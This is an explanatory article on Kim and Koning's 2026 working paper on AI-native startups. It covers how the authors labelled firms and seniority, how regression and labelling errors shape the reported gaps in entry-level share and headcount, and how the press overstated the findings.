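# The Harvard and INSEAD study of entry-level jobs at AI-native startups

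## What is the study, and what did it report?

*AI-Native Firms* (2026), a working paper by Hyunjin Kim of INSEAD and Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School, examines how startups built around artificial intelligence staff themselves. Kim and Koning compared these startups with others founded in the same industry at about the same time. The AI startups had fewer employees, flatter hierarchies and a smaller share of entry-level workers. The gap in entry-level workers, roughly 15%, drew most of the press attention because it seemed to confirm a common fear that AI is removing the jobs in which people start their careers.

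### The paper and its authors

*AI-Native Firms* is a 64-page working paper dated 9 June 2026. It is posted on SSRN, an online repository where social scientists share their papers, and INSEAD also lists it among its own working papers. Researchers circulate working papers before a journal has refereed and accepted them. In economics and management this stage can last for years, and estimates often differ between versions, so the figures that newspapers quoted in the summer of 2026 could still change.

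Kim is an assistant professor of strategy. Koning is an associate professor of business administration and co-directs the Tech for All Lab at the HBS AI Institute. They had already worked together on AI in young companies in *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment on 515 high-growth startups that they released with Dahyeon Kim in March 2026. Some of the startups received information about how other firms had reorganised production around AI, and these found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy.

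*AI-Native Firms* has no such intervention. Kim and Koning observed companies as they were, and they warn that their findings are correlational rather than causal, as the human-resources trade site HCAMag reports in *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*

### Startups, venture capital and Y Combinator

A startup is a young company that aims to grow fast, usually by selling a new product. Growing fast costs money long before sales can cover it, and banks are reluctant to lend to a company with no profits and few assets to seize if it fails. So the founders sell part of the company, usually to a venture capital firm. These firms pool money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families and buy stakes in many young companies, expecting large gains from a few to make up for poor returns on most. A startup funded this way is called "venture-backed". US venture investment totaled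 $144.9 billion across 3,644 deals in the second quarter of 2026, according to a count by the accounting firm KPMG cited in Teo (2026), *AI-native companies are testing a leaner model of scale*, an opinion piece for Newsweek.

Each deal also puts a price on the whole company. If an investor pays $2 million for a tenth of the shares, the company is worth $20 million on paper, and that figure is its valuation. Many startups have no profits to compare, so researchers often judge their performance by their valuations instead. This is reasonable, but a valuation reflects what investors expect of a company as well as what it has achieved so far.

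Y Combinator is the best-known American accelerator, an investor that gives very early-stage startups a modest sum and a few months of coaching, and introduces them to larger investors. *Follow the money* (2024), a study that uses descriptions of startups to estimate which occupations AI could affect, reports that Y Combinator launched in 2005 and that its website lists more than 5,000 startups. Y Combinator admits startups in batches named after a season and a year, so W20 is winter 2020 and F24 is fall 2024. Kim and Koning drew on the batches from W20 to F24, nearly 2,900 startups according to HCAMag. They added a broader sample of US venture-backed startups whose first financing closed between 2020 and 2024.

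Y Combinator is useful to researchers partly because its website briefly describes each company and tags it by field and technology. *Follow the money* used the tags to identify 958 AI startups that Y Combinator had funded up to March 2024. More than half of them dated from after 2020, so the period Kim and Koning chose is when AI startups became common there.

It also makes it essential to compare startups of similar age. A company that joined Y Combinator in 2020 has had four more years to hire than one that joined in 2024. If AI startups are mostly recent, a plain average would show them to be small even if AI had no effect on their size. Economists handle this by comparing companies within a cohort, which in this study means startups that entered Y Combinator, or closed their first financing, at about the same time. The abstract's phrase "industry-cohort" means that Kim and Koning also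 matched on industry, so a health startup from 2022 is compared with other health startups from 2022.

### Why economists look at new firms

A large insurer that adopts AI already has thousands of employees with contracts, managers with departments to run, and a promotion ladder that depends on hiring graduates every year. If its directors decided that a very different mix of staff would now suit the work better, the change would still take years of departures and retraining. They would also need the agreement of many managers who could lose their departments.

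A startup with four people has none of this to undo. Its founders choose each new employee with that year's tools available to them. If a new technology changes which people a company needs, the change may therefore show in new companies before old ones. In this sense, Kim and Koning, quoted in HCAMag, call the startups they studied "an early window" into a shift in what organisations look like.

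Other researchers have reasoned the same way. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) uses registration records of new firms to test whether generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) lets founders start with smaller teams. It divides the map into small cells and counts the AI patents produced in each between 2010 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The hypothesis is that places with more AI expertise were better prepared to use the new tools when they arrived. The paper measures a firm's structure by the number of shareholders and executive team members at founding.

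Those measures cover only the people at the top. Kim and Koning linked each startup to workforce records that show what its employees do and how senior their jobs are, which is why their paper can address junior jobs.

Venture-backed startups employ a small part of the workforce and attract unusual founders and staff. A pattern among them may be an early sign of what other employers will do, or it may remain limited to startups.

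### What makes a firm AI-native

Kim and Koning use "AI-native" for firms built around AI capabilities. Teo contrasts these firms with companies that adapt existing operations to use AI. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* (2026) gives a fuller definition, in which these startups use AI internally to make employees more productive and embed it in products so that customers can automate work that once took a team of people.

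Each shift corresponds to a possible reason such a firm would be organised differently, which Kim and Koning call a channel. In the process channel, AI changes how the firm's own staff work, as when a programmer writes code with an AI assistant. In the product channel, AI does work within the product that staff would otherwise do for customers, as when a tutoring app answers questions that pupils would have asked a human tutor.

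The definition is more detailed than the labels in the data, where Kim and Koning had to classify each startup as AI or non-AI from tags and descriptions.

Small companies can use the product channel because of foundation models. These are large general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on which other firms can build products. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the models at great expense and charge others for access. A startup that wants to automate invoicing can send an invoice to a model over the internet and get the extracted details back for a small fee per request. It does not have to train a model or hire clerks. Kim and Koning write, in the passage that HCAMag quotes, that firms may increasingly "import capabilities from foundation models rather than build them through people".

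This became much more feasible over the years they studied. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, in the middle of the period. An AI startup from the winter 2020 batch started before any comparable service was on sale, while one from 2024 could build on several from its first day.

### The main findings

The abstract reports several differences between shares, which are easy to misread. Kim and Koning's 15% is a relative difference. If 20% of employees at ordinary startups were entry-level, a share 15% lower would be 17%, because 15% of 20 is 3. That is a drop of three percentage points, whereas a drop of 15 percentage points would leave a share of only 5%. HCAMag gives the actual gap in entry-level share as roughly four percentage points.

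Kim and Koning found that AI-native firms are 25% smaller than non-AI startups in the same industry and cohort. Engineers make up a 13% greater share of their staff, while the shares for managers and for entry-level workers are both about 15% smaller. The firms also have flatter hierarchies, by half a seniority level. Their valuations are comparable, which implies more value per employee. Kim and Koning also analyzed the text of product descriptions and job postings, and found that building AI into the product, beyond adding AI tools to existing work, is a primary way startups scale up "knowledge work" without large teams of knowledge workers.

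### How the press reported it

Economists noticed the paper first. In June 2026, the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract under the title *AI-Native Firms*, called the work very important, and credited the economist Luis Garicano for pointing it out. The blog also cautioned that the results predate the newest and best AI tools, which is fair because the youngest startups in the samples date from 2024.

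Forbes published *AI-native firms are flatter, leaner, and more valuable* (2026) on 28 June. Most of the news coverage followed in the first days of July. On 5 July, The Next Web credited Business Insider with the first report. The same day, Sina carried a summary by the Chinese technology site IT Home, *哈佛大学研究：AI原生初创企业减少入门级岗位招聘* (2026) ("Harvard study: AI-native startups cut entry-level hiring"), which also cited Business Insider. Fortune published Burleigh (2026), *AI start-ups are snubbing entry-level talent in favor of Silicon Valley men*, on 7 July.

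The emphasis of the coverage changed over time. The Forbes title is about the shape and value of companies, while the July headlines are about who gets hired. The Next Web read the paper as evidence that AI is concentrating opportunity among people who already have strong credentials, contrary to the hope that it would let juniors do more advanced work. By late October the focus was back on companies. Teo used the research to ask whether growth still requires larger workforces and more layers of management, but cautioned that the findings do not prove that smaller teams are more productive.

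Some of the July wording goes further than the paper's results. Burleigh wrote that AI-native firms employ around 15% fewer entry-level workers, but the 15% in the abstract refers to the entry-level share of staff, not the number of workers. Because AI-native firms are also a quarter smaller, the typical gap in the number of entry-level workers per firm should be wider than 15%.

"Snubbing" is a different sort of overstatement. It describes how a company treats applicants, but the workforce records cover only the people who work there. A startup could have few juniors because it rejects them, because it never advertises junior jobs, or because few apply.

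The paper defines entry-level workers by seniority, not age, although Burleigh also wrote that the new startups are turning away young workers. Kim and Koning count anyone whose job falls in the lowest seniority band of the workforce data, which can include a 45-year-old who has just changed careers.

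## How did the researchers identify AI-native startups and entry-level workers?

Kim and Koning labelled a startup as AI or non-AI based on the tags it chose and how it described itself. To identify entry-level workers, they relied on Revelio Labs, a company that estimates people's seniority from their online profiles. Both sets of labels contain errors. Some would hide part of a real gap between AI startups and others, and some could create a gap where none exists.

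### The Y Combinator startups and their tags

Startups in Y Combinator's online directory have short tags such as "artificial-intelligence" or "hr-tech". According to Antoine Buteau's *The Rise of the AI Native Firm*, a detailed summary of the working paper, 990 (34.2%) of the 2,891 startups in the batches from winter 2020 to fall 2024 had tagged themselves as AI startups. The other 1,901 form the comparison group.

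The tag is broad. Y Combinator's list of AI startups (2026) includes Checkr, an 800-employee company from the summer 2014 batch that screens job applicants, though Checkr is too old to be in the study. A company can have the tag because AI performs the service it sells or because a fairly conventional product uses some machine learning. Kim and Koning's idea of an AI-native firm also includes staff using AI in their own work, which a tag about the product does not capture.

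### Finding AI startups in PitchBook

Kim and Koning used PitchBook, a commercial database of private companies and their investors, to see whether the pattern extends beyond Y Combinator. This second sample includes tens of thousands of venture-backed companies, according to HCAMag. Most of them never went through Y Combinator and therefore have no tag, so Kim and Koning trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new cases. The examples were presumably the Y Combinator startups, which already had tags.

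The researchers first used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model to turn each company's description into an embedding, a list of up to 3,072 numbers that represents the text's meaning. The numbers work like coordinates, so texts with similar meanings are close together even if they share few words. For example, "agents that chase unpaid invoices" is close to "automated debt collection" and far from "oat milk delivered weekly".

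The classifier is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree sorts startups through a series of yes-or-no questions about their coordinates (is number 212 above 0.03?) until each startup lands in a group made up mostly of AI startups or mostly of others. A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its training examples. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a different random sample of startups and can use only a random selection of coordinates at each question, so the quirks differ from tree to tree and largely cancel out when the trees' results are averaged. The average is the startup's AI score, a probability between 0 and 1.

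Kim and Koning judged the classifier by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen AI startup a higher score than a randomly chosen non-AI startup. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Antoine Buteau reports a cross-validated AUC of 0.81, which means Kim and Koning tested the classifier on startups that were not used to train it.

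An AUC of 0.81 means the classifier puts roughly one pair in five in the wrong order. It is accurate enough to find a pattern across tens of thousands of companies, but many individual scores will be misleading. If the Y Combinator tags served as the correct answers, the AUC measures only how well the classifier reproduces those tags, including any mistakes in them.

### How Revelio Labs turns profiles into seniority levels

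Y Combinator and PitchBook don't list each startup's staff and their ranks, so Kim and Koning linked both samples to data from Revelio Labs, which collects public professional profiles, or online résumés. The collection has more than 1.1 billion profiles, according to *Revelio Labs*, a catalogue page from WRDS, the Wharton service that supplies the data to universities.

A profile lists a person's current and past positions, including the company, job title and location, and often describes the work. Revelio Labs' *RPLS Methodology* explains how the company removes fake accounts, using signals such as numbers in a name or too few connections for the person's supposed seniority. Revelio also groups titles that involve similar activities into occupations, so researchers can count a company's engineers even when their titles vary.

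To find a startup, Revelio compares the startup's name, website and other identifiers with those of the companies in its database. It scores each possible match from 0 to 1 and picks the one with the highest score. Kim and Koning matched 2,233 of the Y Combinator startups this way, or 77.2%, using records as of January 2025.

Job titles alone are a poor guide to seniority, since an "associate" at a law firm and an "associate" in a shop have little in common. Revelio Labs' *Methodologies* describes a model that gives each person three separate scores:

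- one based on the current job, including the title, company and industry;
- one based on job history, such as how long the person held earlier positions and how senior they were;
- one based on age.

Revelio averages the three into a single continuous score. To convert the scores into seven levels, it looks at the scores of people whose titles contain familiar words such as "junior", "senior" or "director", and assigns each score to its most likely level.

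| Level | Name | Examples of titles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry | Accounting intern, software engineer trainee, paralegal |
| 2 | Junior | Junior software QA engineer, legal adviser |
| 3 | Associate | Senior tax accountant, lead electrical engineer, attorney |
| 4 | Manager | Account manager, lead lawyer |
| 5 | Director | VP of network engineering, head of legal |
| 6 | Executive | Managing director of treasury, law firm partner |
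| 7 | Senior executive | CFO, COO, CEO |

The study's entry-level workers are those at level 1 on this scale. Level 2 is called "junior", so someone with "junior" in their title may well fall outside the entry-level count. The press used "juniors" and "entry-level workers" interchangeably.

Level 1 probably covers many ordinary first jobs as well as the interns and trainees named in its example titles. The gap in entry-level share between AI-native and comparison startups is about four percentage points, or about 15%, which implies that roughly a quarter of staff at the comparison startups are entry-level. Interns and trainees alone are unlikely to fill that many jobs.

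Although "entry-level" refers to the job, a worker's age also affects the classification. A 45-year-old who has just changed careers can still be placed in level 1, but is less likely to be placed there than a 22-year-old with the same title, because the age score raises the older worker's average. If AI startups hire slightly older people for identical jobs, the data will show fewer entry-level workers at those startups.

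These records let Kim and Koning calculate each startup's headcount and its entry-level share. They measured hierarchy depth by counting how many of the seven levels appear in the company. Depth depends partly on size, because a company of three people can have at most three levels. Part of the flatter hierarchy at AI startups could therefore be due to their smaller headcount rather than to how they organise work.

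### The comparison as a regression

A regression estimates how an outcome differs between groups while holding other things constant. In outline, the comparison is

$$Y_i = \beta \, \text{AI}_i + \gamma_{g(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

$Y_i$ is an outcome for startup $i$, such as its entry-level share. $\text{AI}_i$ equals 1 for an AI startup and 0 for any other. $\gamma_{g(i)}$ is a baseline for the startup's industry-cohort, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains unexplained. The coefficient $\beta$ is the average difference between AI and non-AI startups in the same industry-cohort. If the outcome is the entry-level share and $\beta$ is −0.04, the share at AI startups is on average four percentage points lower than at their peers.

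Researchers usually take the logarithm of headcount, so that the coefficient expresses a proportional difference. A $\beta$ of about −0.29 then means that AI startups have 25% fewer employees, because $e^{-0.29}$ is about 0.75.

HCAMag reports that the average AI startup in the Y Combinator sample had about 13 workers, compared with 42 at the average non-AI startup. AI startups are therefore 69% smaller on raw averages, but only about 25% smaller after controlling for industry and cohort. Much of the raw difference comes from the startups' ages and industries.

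A few large companies can also distort a raw average. In *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped*, Kevin Meyer compares two mental-health startups. Legion Health uses AI and has 28 employees, while Intellect relies on human therapists and has 446. Adding one company of Intellect's size to twenty startups with 20 employees each would raise the average from 20 to about 40, but an average taken in logarithms would rise only to about 23. Meyer treats this comparison as the whole argument, but the gap between the two companies is far wider than the typical gap.

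Some industry-cohorts count more than others towards $\beta$. In an ordinary regression of this form, each group's weight is proportional to $n\,p\,(1-p)$, where $n$ is the number of startups in the group and $p$ is the fraction that are AI startups. A group of 20 has a weight of 5 if ten are AI startups and 1.8 if eighteen are. A group made up entirely of AI startups has no weight, because it has no other startups to compare them with. Some industries may therefore add little to the estimate in recent cohorts, where AI startups are most common and had good AI tools from their first day.

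The regression adjusts only for the differences it includes. If AI startups attract more experienced founders, for instance, that difference stays in the estimate, so $\beta$ alone does not show what AI causes.

### Errors in the AI label

If some startups are mislabelled but otherwise typical of their true kind, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $(a - b)$, where $a$ is the fraction of startups labelled AI that are actually AI-native, and $b$ is the fraction of startups labelled non-AI that are actually AI-native. If $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.1, the measured gap is 70% of the true one, so a true difference of 5.7 percentage points in entry-level share would appear as about four points.

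Careless or overly broad tagging mostly shrinks the measured gap between the two groups. Including a company like Checkr makes the AI group look more like ordinary startups, while an AI-native company that did not use the tag ends up in the comparison group and makes it look more like the AI group.

The PitchBook results fit this only in part. HCAMag reports a headcount gap of 12% there, about half the gap in the Y Combinator sample, as expected from a noisier label. But Antoine Buteau reports a much larger difference in the share of engineers in PitchBook, 18 percentage points against 5 in the Y Combinator sample. Random mislabelling cannot widen a gap, though differences between the companies in the two samples may explain it. The classifier could also contribute. It works from descriptions, and companies with many engineers may describe themselves in more technical language. If the classifier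 mistakes that language for AI, it will place engineer-heavy companies in the AI group and exaggerate the difference.

Startups also change direction, and the directory shows what a company does now. Y Combinator's *Legion Health* page lists the company in the summer 2021 batch, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and now describes it as AI-native. Unless Kim and Koning had access to tags saved when each batch joined, some of their AI startups may not have started as AI companies.

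The effect of a pivot depends on its timing. If a company hired a conventional team and later turned to AI, that team counts in the AI group, which makes the gap look smaller. But many startups pivot because their first product failed, when they have hired few people or laid some off. These companies would make AI startups look small because of the earlier failure rather than their use of AI.

Some companies claim to use AI because investors and customers like to hear it. Emerging Europe's *Plug and pray* reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, in March 2024 for selling AI capabilities they did not have. The commission's head of enforcement called the practice "AI washing". Startup directory tags get far less scrutiny than statements to a regulator, and Antoine Buteau lists tags chosen for marketing among the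 study's limitations.

If ordinary, healthy startups add the tag for show, they dilute the AI group and shrink the gap. But struggling startups have the strongest reason to add it, which is a problem for the study because they tend to be small and short of money, so they would widen the gap in headcount. They may also employ few entry-level workers simply because they have stopped hiring.

### Other ways to measure a company's AI

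A different definition of an AI company could produce a different answer even if every label were correct. In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina (2026) reviews the data economists use to identify AI companies and argues that studies can reach different conclusions because they start from different measures. Depending on the dataset, these measures cover inventing AI, using it, building AI skills in-house, or buying AI from outside. Some are based on what companies actually do, and others on what investors believe about them.

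The Y Combinator tag is a company's own description of itself, written partly for investors and customers. It can identify a startup that buys all its AI from a foundation model company. In a 2024 article, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues measured companies' investment in AI using job histories for 535 million people and 180 million job vacancies. That staff-based method suits a bank with a department of machine-learning specialists, but it could easily miss a ten-person startup whose programmers send requests to ChatGPT's underlying model, because the startup might not employ any such specialists.

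Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used a third method. They searched text for "GenAI integrator" roles, jobs that involve bringing generative AI into a company's work, and applied this to résumé data on 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. Their measure identifies existing employers that adopt AI, while Kim and Koning's identifies young companies that sell it, so the two studies could disagree about junior jobs and both be right about the companies they examined.

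The wording of a survey question can change the result. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed the question to cover any business function. St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the measured adoption rate then rose from about 10% to 17%. The rate rose because many businesses were already using AI in areas the old question left out, such as marketing and administration.

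Besides using the tag, Kim and Koning searched job postings for the names of AI tools and used a language model to sort startups by the role AI plays in their products. These measures help separate the process channel from the product channel, but the main reported gap in entry-level workers still comes from comparing startups labelled AI with those labelled non-AI.

### Errors in counting and ranking the staff

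Kim and Koning could not match 658 of the 2,891 Y Combinator startups to Revelio's records. The missing startups are probably among the smallest, since a company of two founders leaves little trace online, and some may have closed or changed their names. Very small companies also have few entry-level workers. If more of the missing startups are AI startups, the remaining AI startups will be larger and have a higher share of entry-level workers than AI startups in general, so the study will understate how far AI startups fall below other startups on both measures. If the missing startups are mostly non-AI companies that stayed tiny or failed, the study will overstate these gaps. Comparing the two groups' match rates within each cohort would show which is more likely.

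Acquisitions cause a related problem. According to Revelio Labs' *FAQs*, the company by default counts an acquired business as part of its parent, even for the years before the sale. For example, it counts Whole Foods staff from 2008 onwards as Amazon staff, although Amazon bought the chain in 2017. Clients can request separate data for subsidiaries. Otherwise, a startup bought by a large company could disappear from the data or appear to have thousands of employees, and the group with more acquisitions would look too large.

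Revelio's raw data leaves out people without online profiles, so Revelio weights the people it does include by occupation and country. If 90% of American engineers have a profile, each engineer in the data counts as about 1.1 people, and if only a quarter of German nurses do, each nurse counts as four. The weights cannot correct for a particular startup whose staff avoid such sites, or for entry-level workers who are less likely to have a profile than senior colleagues in the same occupation.

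If entry-level workers are equally likely to be missing from the data at both kinds of startup, the data will understate their share at both, and the relative gap will change little. But non-AI startups employ more people in operations and sales, and operations workers in particular may be less likely than engineers to keep a profile. To the extent that the weights don't correct for this, the study undercounts the staff of non-AI startups and makes the gaps look smaller than they are.

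Late profile updates could have the opposite effect, making AI startups look smaller than they are. People often take months to add a new job to their profile. Revelio estimates the missing moves from past patterns, but a year-old startup has little history to base those estimates on. If AI startups were hiring faster in late 2024, more of their newest employees would be missing from the January 2025 data.

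Contractors are harder to match to a startup. Revelio's headcounts include freelancers and temporary staff, unlike many companies' annual reports, but a contractor can count towards a startup only if their profile names it. A customer support worker employed through an outsourcing agency will probably list the agency instead. Whichever group of startups outsources more of its routine work will therefore appear smaller and more senior than it is. AI startups may outsource data labelling, and conventional startups may outsource customer support. The study overstates the gap in entry-level workers if AI startups outsource more than conventional ones, and understates the gap if they outsource less.

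Very small companies often give junior employees senior titles. A 24-year-old in a company of five may be "head of growth" with nobody to manage. Revelio's use of age and job history corrects some of this, since a short career lowers two of the three scores. Any remaining title inflation moves people out of level 1. This probably happens more at smaller companies, and AI startups are smaller, so it would exaggerate the gap in entry-level workers between the two kinds of startup.

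Counting founders similarly distorts the entry-level share, even when every title is accurate. A startup with two founders and ten employees, four of them entry-level, has an entry-level share of four out of twelve, or 33.3%. If the company were 25% smaller, with two founders and seven employees, and the same proportion of those employees were entry-level, the share would be 31.1%, about 7% lower in relative terms. The share would fall because the two founders make up more of the total, even though the company's hiring has not become more senior.

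In this invented case, size alone produces almost half of a 15% gap. The real share could be larger or smaller, depending on how many founders and employees typical startups have. Excluding founders, or comparing startups with equal headcounts, would show how much of the gap comes from hiring.

### What the January 2025 records miss

People working at these startups in January 2025 had joined over the previous five years, and their employers had hired them with the AI tools available at the time in mind. The youngest companies, from the fall 2024 batch, had entered Y Combinator only a few months earlier and had barely begun to hire.

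AI has improved a great deal since January 2025, the date of the workforce records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress with a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes successfully half the time. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models were improving rapidly in the abilities that matter for AI research and development, and that these abilities were getting harder to measure.

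Most of METR's tasks involve software, and engineers are a large part of the staff at these startups. A company that hired an entry-level programmer in 2023 because its AI tools could handle only short pieces of code might not do so today.

Better models could widen the gap if AI startups use their products for even more routine work. They could also narrow it, because startups without an AI tag can now buy the same tools and may hire fewer entry-level workers too. The measured difference would then shrink while entry-level jobs became scarcer in both groups.

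## How big is the gap in entry-level staff, and how else do the teams differ?

The entry-level share of staff is about 15% lower at AI-native startups than at comparable ones, a gap of roughly four percentage points, HCAMag reports. Four points is 15% of about 27, so the entry-level share would be about 27% at the comparison startups and 23% at the AI-native ones. Because both reported figures are rounded, the share at the comparison startups could be anywhere from about 22% to 32%.

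The abstract on SSRN does not state which sample each result comes from. Its 25% gap in headcount and 13% gap in the share of engineers match the figures for the Y Combinator sample, so its results for entry-level workers, managers and hierarchies probably come from that sample too.

It also gives no standard errors, which indicate how far chance could have pushed an estimate from the true value. A rough calculation gives some idea of them. Kim and Koning matched 2,233 Y Combinator startups to staff records, and about 760 of these would have the AI tag if AI startups were as easy to match as the rest. Suppose the entry-level share varies between startups with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. That is a guess, but in a team of 13 luck alone would produce about 12 points. The standard error of the gap is then

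$$25\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{760}+\tfrac{1}{1470}} \approx 1.1 \text{ points}$$

and the 95% range runs from about two points to six. On this guess chance is an unlikely explanation for the whole gap, but a relative difference of 8% or 22% would fit the data almost as well as 15%.

### Share, number and hiring

Kim and Koning estimate that junior employees make up a 15% lower share of staff at AI-native startups. Their estimate does not show that these startups have 15% fewer junior employees or do 15% less junior hiring.

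An ordinary startup with 20 employees, 27% of them entry-level, would have about 5.4 entry-level workers. An AI-native peer that is a quarter smaller would have 15 employees and, at 23%, about 3.4 entry-level workers. The share is 15% lower, but the number of entry-level workers is about 36% lower because the company is also smaller. Burleigh's "around 15% fewer entry-level workers" therefore understates the gap in numbers by more than half.

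The same multiplication works for the other groups of staff, using the Y Combinator gap in headcount:

| Group | Difference in share of staff | Implied difference in number per startup |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level workers | about 15% lower | 36% lower |
| Managers | about 15% lower | 36% lower |
| Engineers | 13% higher | 15% lower |
| Senior workers | about 20% higher | 10% lower |

On these figures an AI-native startup has fewer people in all four groups, even the ones that make up more of its staff.

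Multiplying averages gives only an approximate answer, because a startup's size and its entry-level share may be connected. For example, one ordinary startup might have 10 employees and an entry-level share of 10%, and another might have 30 employees and a share of 44%. Their average size is 20 and their average share is 27%, as in the example above, but they employ 1 and 13.2 entry-level workers, an average of 7.1 rather than 5.4. If the small company had the 44% share and the large one the 10%, the average would be 3.7. The 36% is a fair estimate only if the link between size and share is about as strong among AI-native startups as among the others.

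In the PitchBook sample, where AI startups are only 12% smaller, a 15% lower share would mean about 25% fewer entry-level workers per company.

Hiring is harder to infer. Kim and Koning looked at who worked at each startup in January 2025, and the number of juniors on that date depends on how long people stay in entry-level jobs as well as on how many the company hires. If two startups each hire three entry-level workers a year, and new hires stay at that level for an average of two years at the first and 1.7 years at the second before being promoted or leaving, the first will eventually have about six entry-level workers at any time and the second about 5.1. The second would have 15% fewer despite identical hiring. Either faster promotion or higher turnover could cause that gap, though junior employees would feel very differently about the two.

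This matters less for very young companies. Everyone on staff at a new startup in January 2025 had joined recently, and few people who started an entry-level job in mid-2024 would have had time to be promoted. The staff list is therefore close to a list of hires for the 2024 batches, but less so for the 2020 batches, which had almost five years of promotions and departures.

The Next Web's headline, that AI-native startups "hire fewer juniors", is probably right about the number each company has hired, since a company with roughly a third fewer juniors on staff has most likely recruited fewer of them. But the 15% does not measure the gap in hiring. To estimate that, Kim and Koning would need to count the people who started entry-level jobs at each startup in each quarter and compare that number with the total who started there.

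### Why the raw difference in headcount shrinks to 25%

AI startups in the Y Combinator sample averaged about 13 employees, against 42 at the others. Within the same industry and cohort the gap is only 25%. An invented example with two cohorts produces both results at once:

| Cohort | Non-AI startups | Their average headcount | AI startups | Their average headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 70 | 56 | 20 | 42 |
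| Recent | 30 | 8 | 80 | 6 |
| Both | 100 | 41.6 | 100 | 13.2 |

In each cohort, the AI startups are exactly 25% smaller than the non-AI startups. With both cohorts combined, they are 68% smaller, because four in five of them are recent and have barely started hiring, while most of the non-AI startups have had years to grow. Comparing within cohorts removes this difference in age.

The real AI startups skew young too, as the Y Combinator tags in *Follow the money* showed.

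Industry has a similar effect. A startup that runs clinics or delivers meals needs staff in every city it serves, unlike one that sells software to programmers. If AI startups are more common in software, they will look small beside the average startup for reasons that have little to do with AI. Even the 25% figure is an average over very different industries. In services such as healthcare and media, AI-native firms have roughly 30% of their peers' headcount, according to HCAMag.

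The less accurate AI label in the PitchBook data could account for nearly all of the difference between the 12% gap there and the 25% gap. A classifier with an AUC of 0.81 can label about 73% of AI startups and 73% of other startups correctly, assuming that the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. If 34% of the companies were AI startups, as in Y Combinator, AI startups would make up 58% of the companies labelled AI and 16% of the rest. That difference of 42 percentage points means that the measured gap would be about 42% of the true one, so a true headcount gap of 25% would appear as about 11%.

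This assumes the Y Combinator tags are correct and ignores real differences between the two sets of companies. But it does mean the PitchBook figure is no reason to think the Y Combinator figure is too high.

### How long the size gap lasts

AI startups remain smaller than their peers for at least three years after they leave Y Combinator, according to Antoine Buteau. *AI First companies*, an article from the Belgian bank BNP Paribas Fortis, also describes their teams as smaller throughout the development phase. If AI startups had only put off hiring until their product worked, the gap should have started to close within those three years, especially as they raise about as much money as their peers.

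The three-year figure comes only from the older startups, though. Only companies that left Y Combinator by January 2022 could have three years of staff records by January 2025, which limits the evidence to batches from winter 2020 to summer 2021. All of those companies entered the accelerator before ChatGPT came out. Some built on earlier kinds of machine learning, and others may have switched to generative AI later. The January 2025 records are too early to show whether a startup that has had good foundation models since its first day would stay small for longer, or grow faster and need more people.

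Closures could also affect the comparison. Suppose a small AI startup can survive on modest sales because it has few salaries to pay, while a conventional startup of the same size has to grow or close. After three years, the AI group would contain many more small companies than the other group. If Kim and Koning compared only startups that were still operating, this would widen the gap even if no company had changed its hiring plans.

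The gap in headcount persists in these accounts, but the gap in entry-level share might not. A startup of eight people may have no one with time to train a beginner, while the same startup a few years later, with 25 people, may have several people who do. If AI startups take longer to reach that size, some of their missing junior jobs could appear later. Comparing the entry-level share at AI and non-AI startups of the same age, for each age, would settle this.

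### Engineers and other staff

According to Antoine Buteau, the engineer share of staff is five percentage points higher at Y Combinator's AI startups than at the comparison startups. This is a 13% relative difference, so engineers must make up about 38% of staff at the comparison startups and about 43% at the AI startups. At those shares, an ordinary startup with 20 employees would have about 7.7 engineers, and an AI-native one with 15 would have about 6.5.

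The AI-native company in this example has five fewer employees, with about one fewer engineer and almost four fewer people in other kinds of work. Antoine Buteau and BNP Paribas Fortis both report lower shares of staff in sales, operations, finance and administration. About two of the five missing jobs are entry-level, and these could include engineering jobs, because the breakdowns by function and by seniority cover the same people.

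The Next Web wrote that AI-native startups employ 13% more engineers, but in the Y Combinator sample they employ about 15% fewer per company, even though engineers make up a larger share of their staff. In PitchBook, the engineer share is 18 points higher and headcount is only 12% lower. AI-native startups there would therefore have more engineers than their peers, because $0.88(s + 0.18)$ is greater than $s$ for any engineer share $s$ the comparison companies could have. That might not hold if the classifier mistook technical language for AI and so inflated the 18-point difference.

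The extra engineers could explain some of the shortage of juniors. Suppose that at every startup, 15% of engineers and 34% of other staff are entry-level. These rates are invented, but they give an overall entry-level share of about 27% when 38% of the staff are engineers. Raising the proportion of engineers to 43% at the same rates lowers the overall share by about one point, a quarter of the gap. If juniors are as common among engineers as among other staff, the extra engineers explain none of the gap. Kim and Koning could check by comparing the startups' entry-level shares within each function, such as engineering or operations.

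Knowing which entry-level roles are missing would matter a good deal to a student choosing a career. If AI startups lack entry-level programmers, then even people with the most relevant training struggle to get in, whereas if they lack entry-level support and sales staff, then they have fewer support and sales jobs at any level.

### Senior workers and managers

The share of senior workers is about 20% higher at AI-native startups, while the share of managers is about 15% lower. Both can be true because an engineer with fifteen years of experience, for example, can hold a senior job without supervising anyone. Burleigh describes experienced staff at these startups as doing specialised technical work instead of managing.

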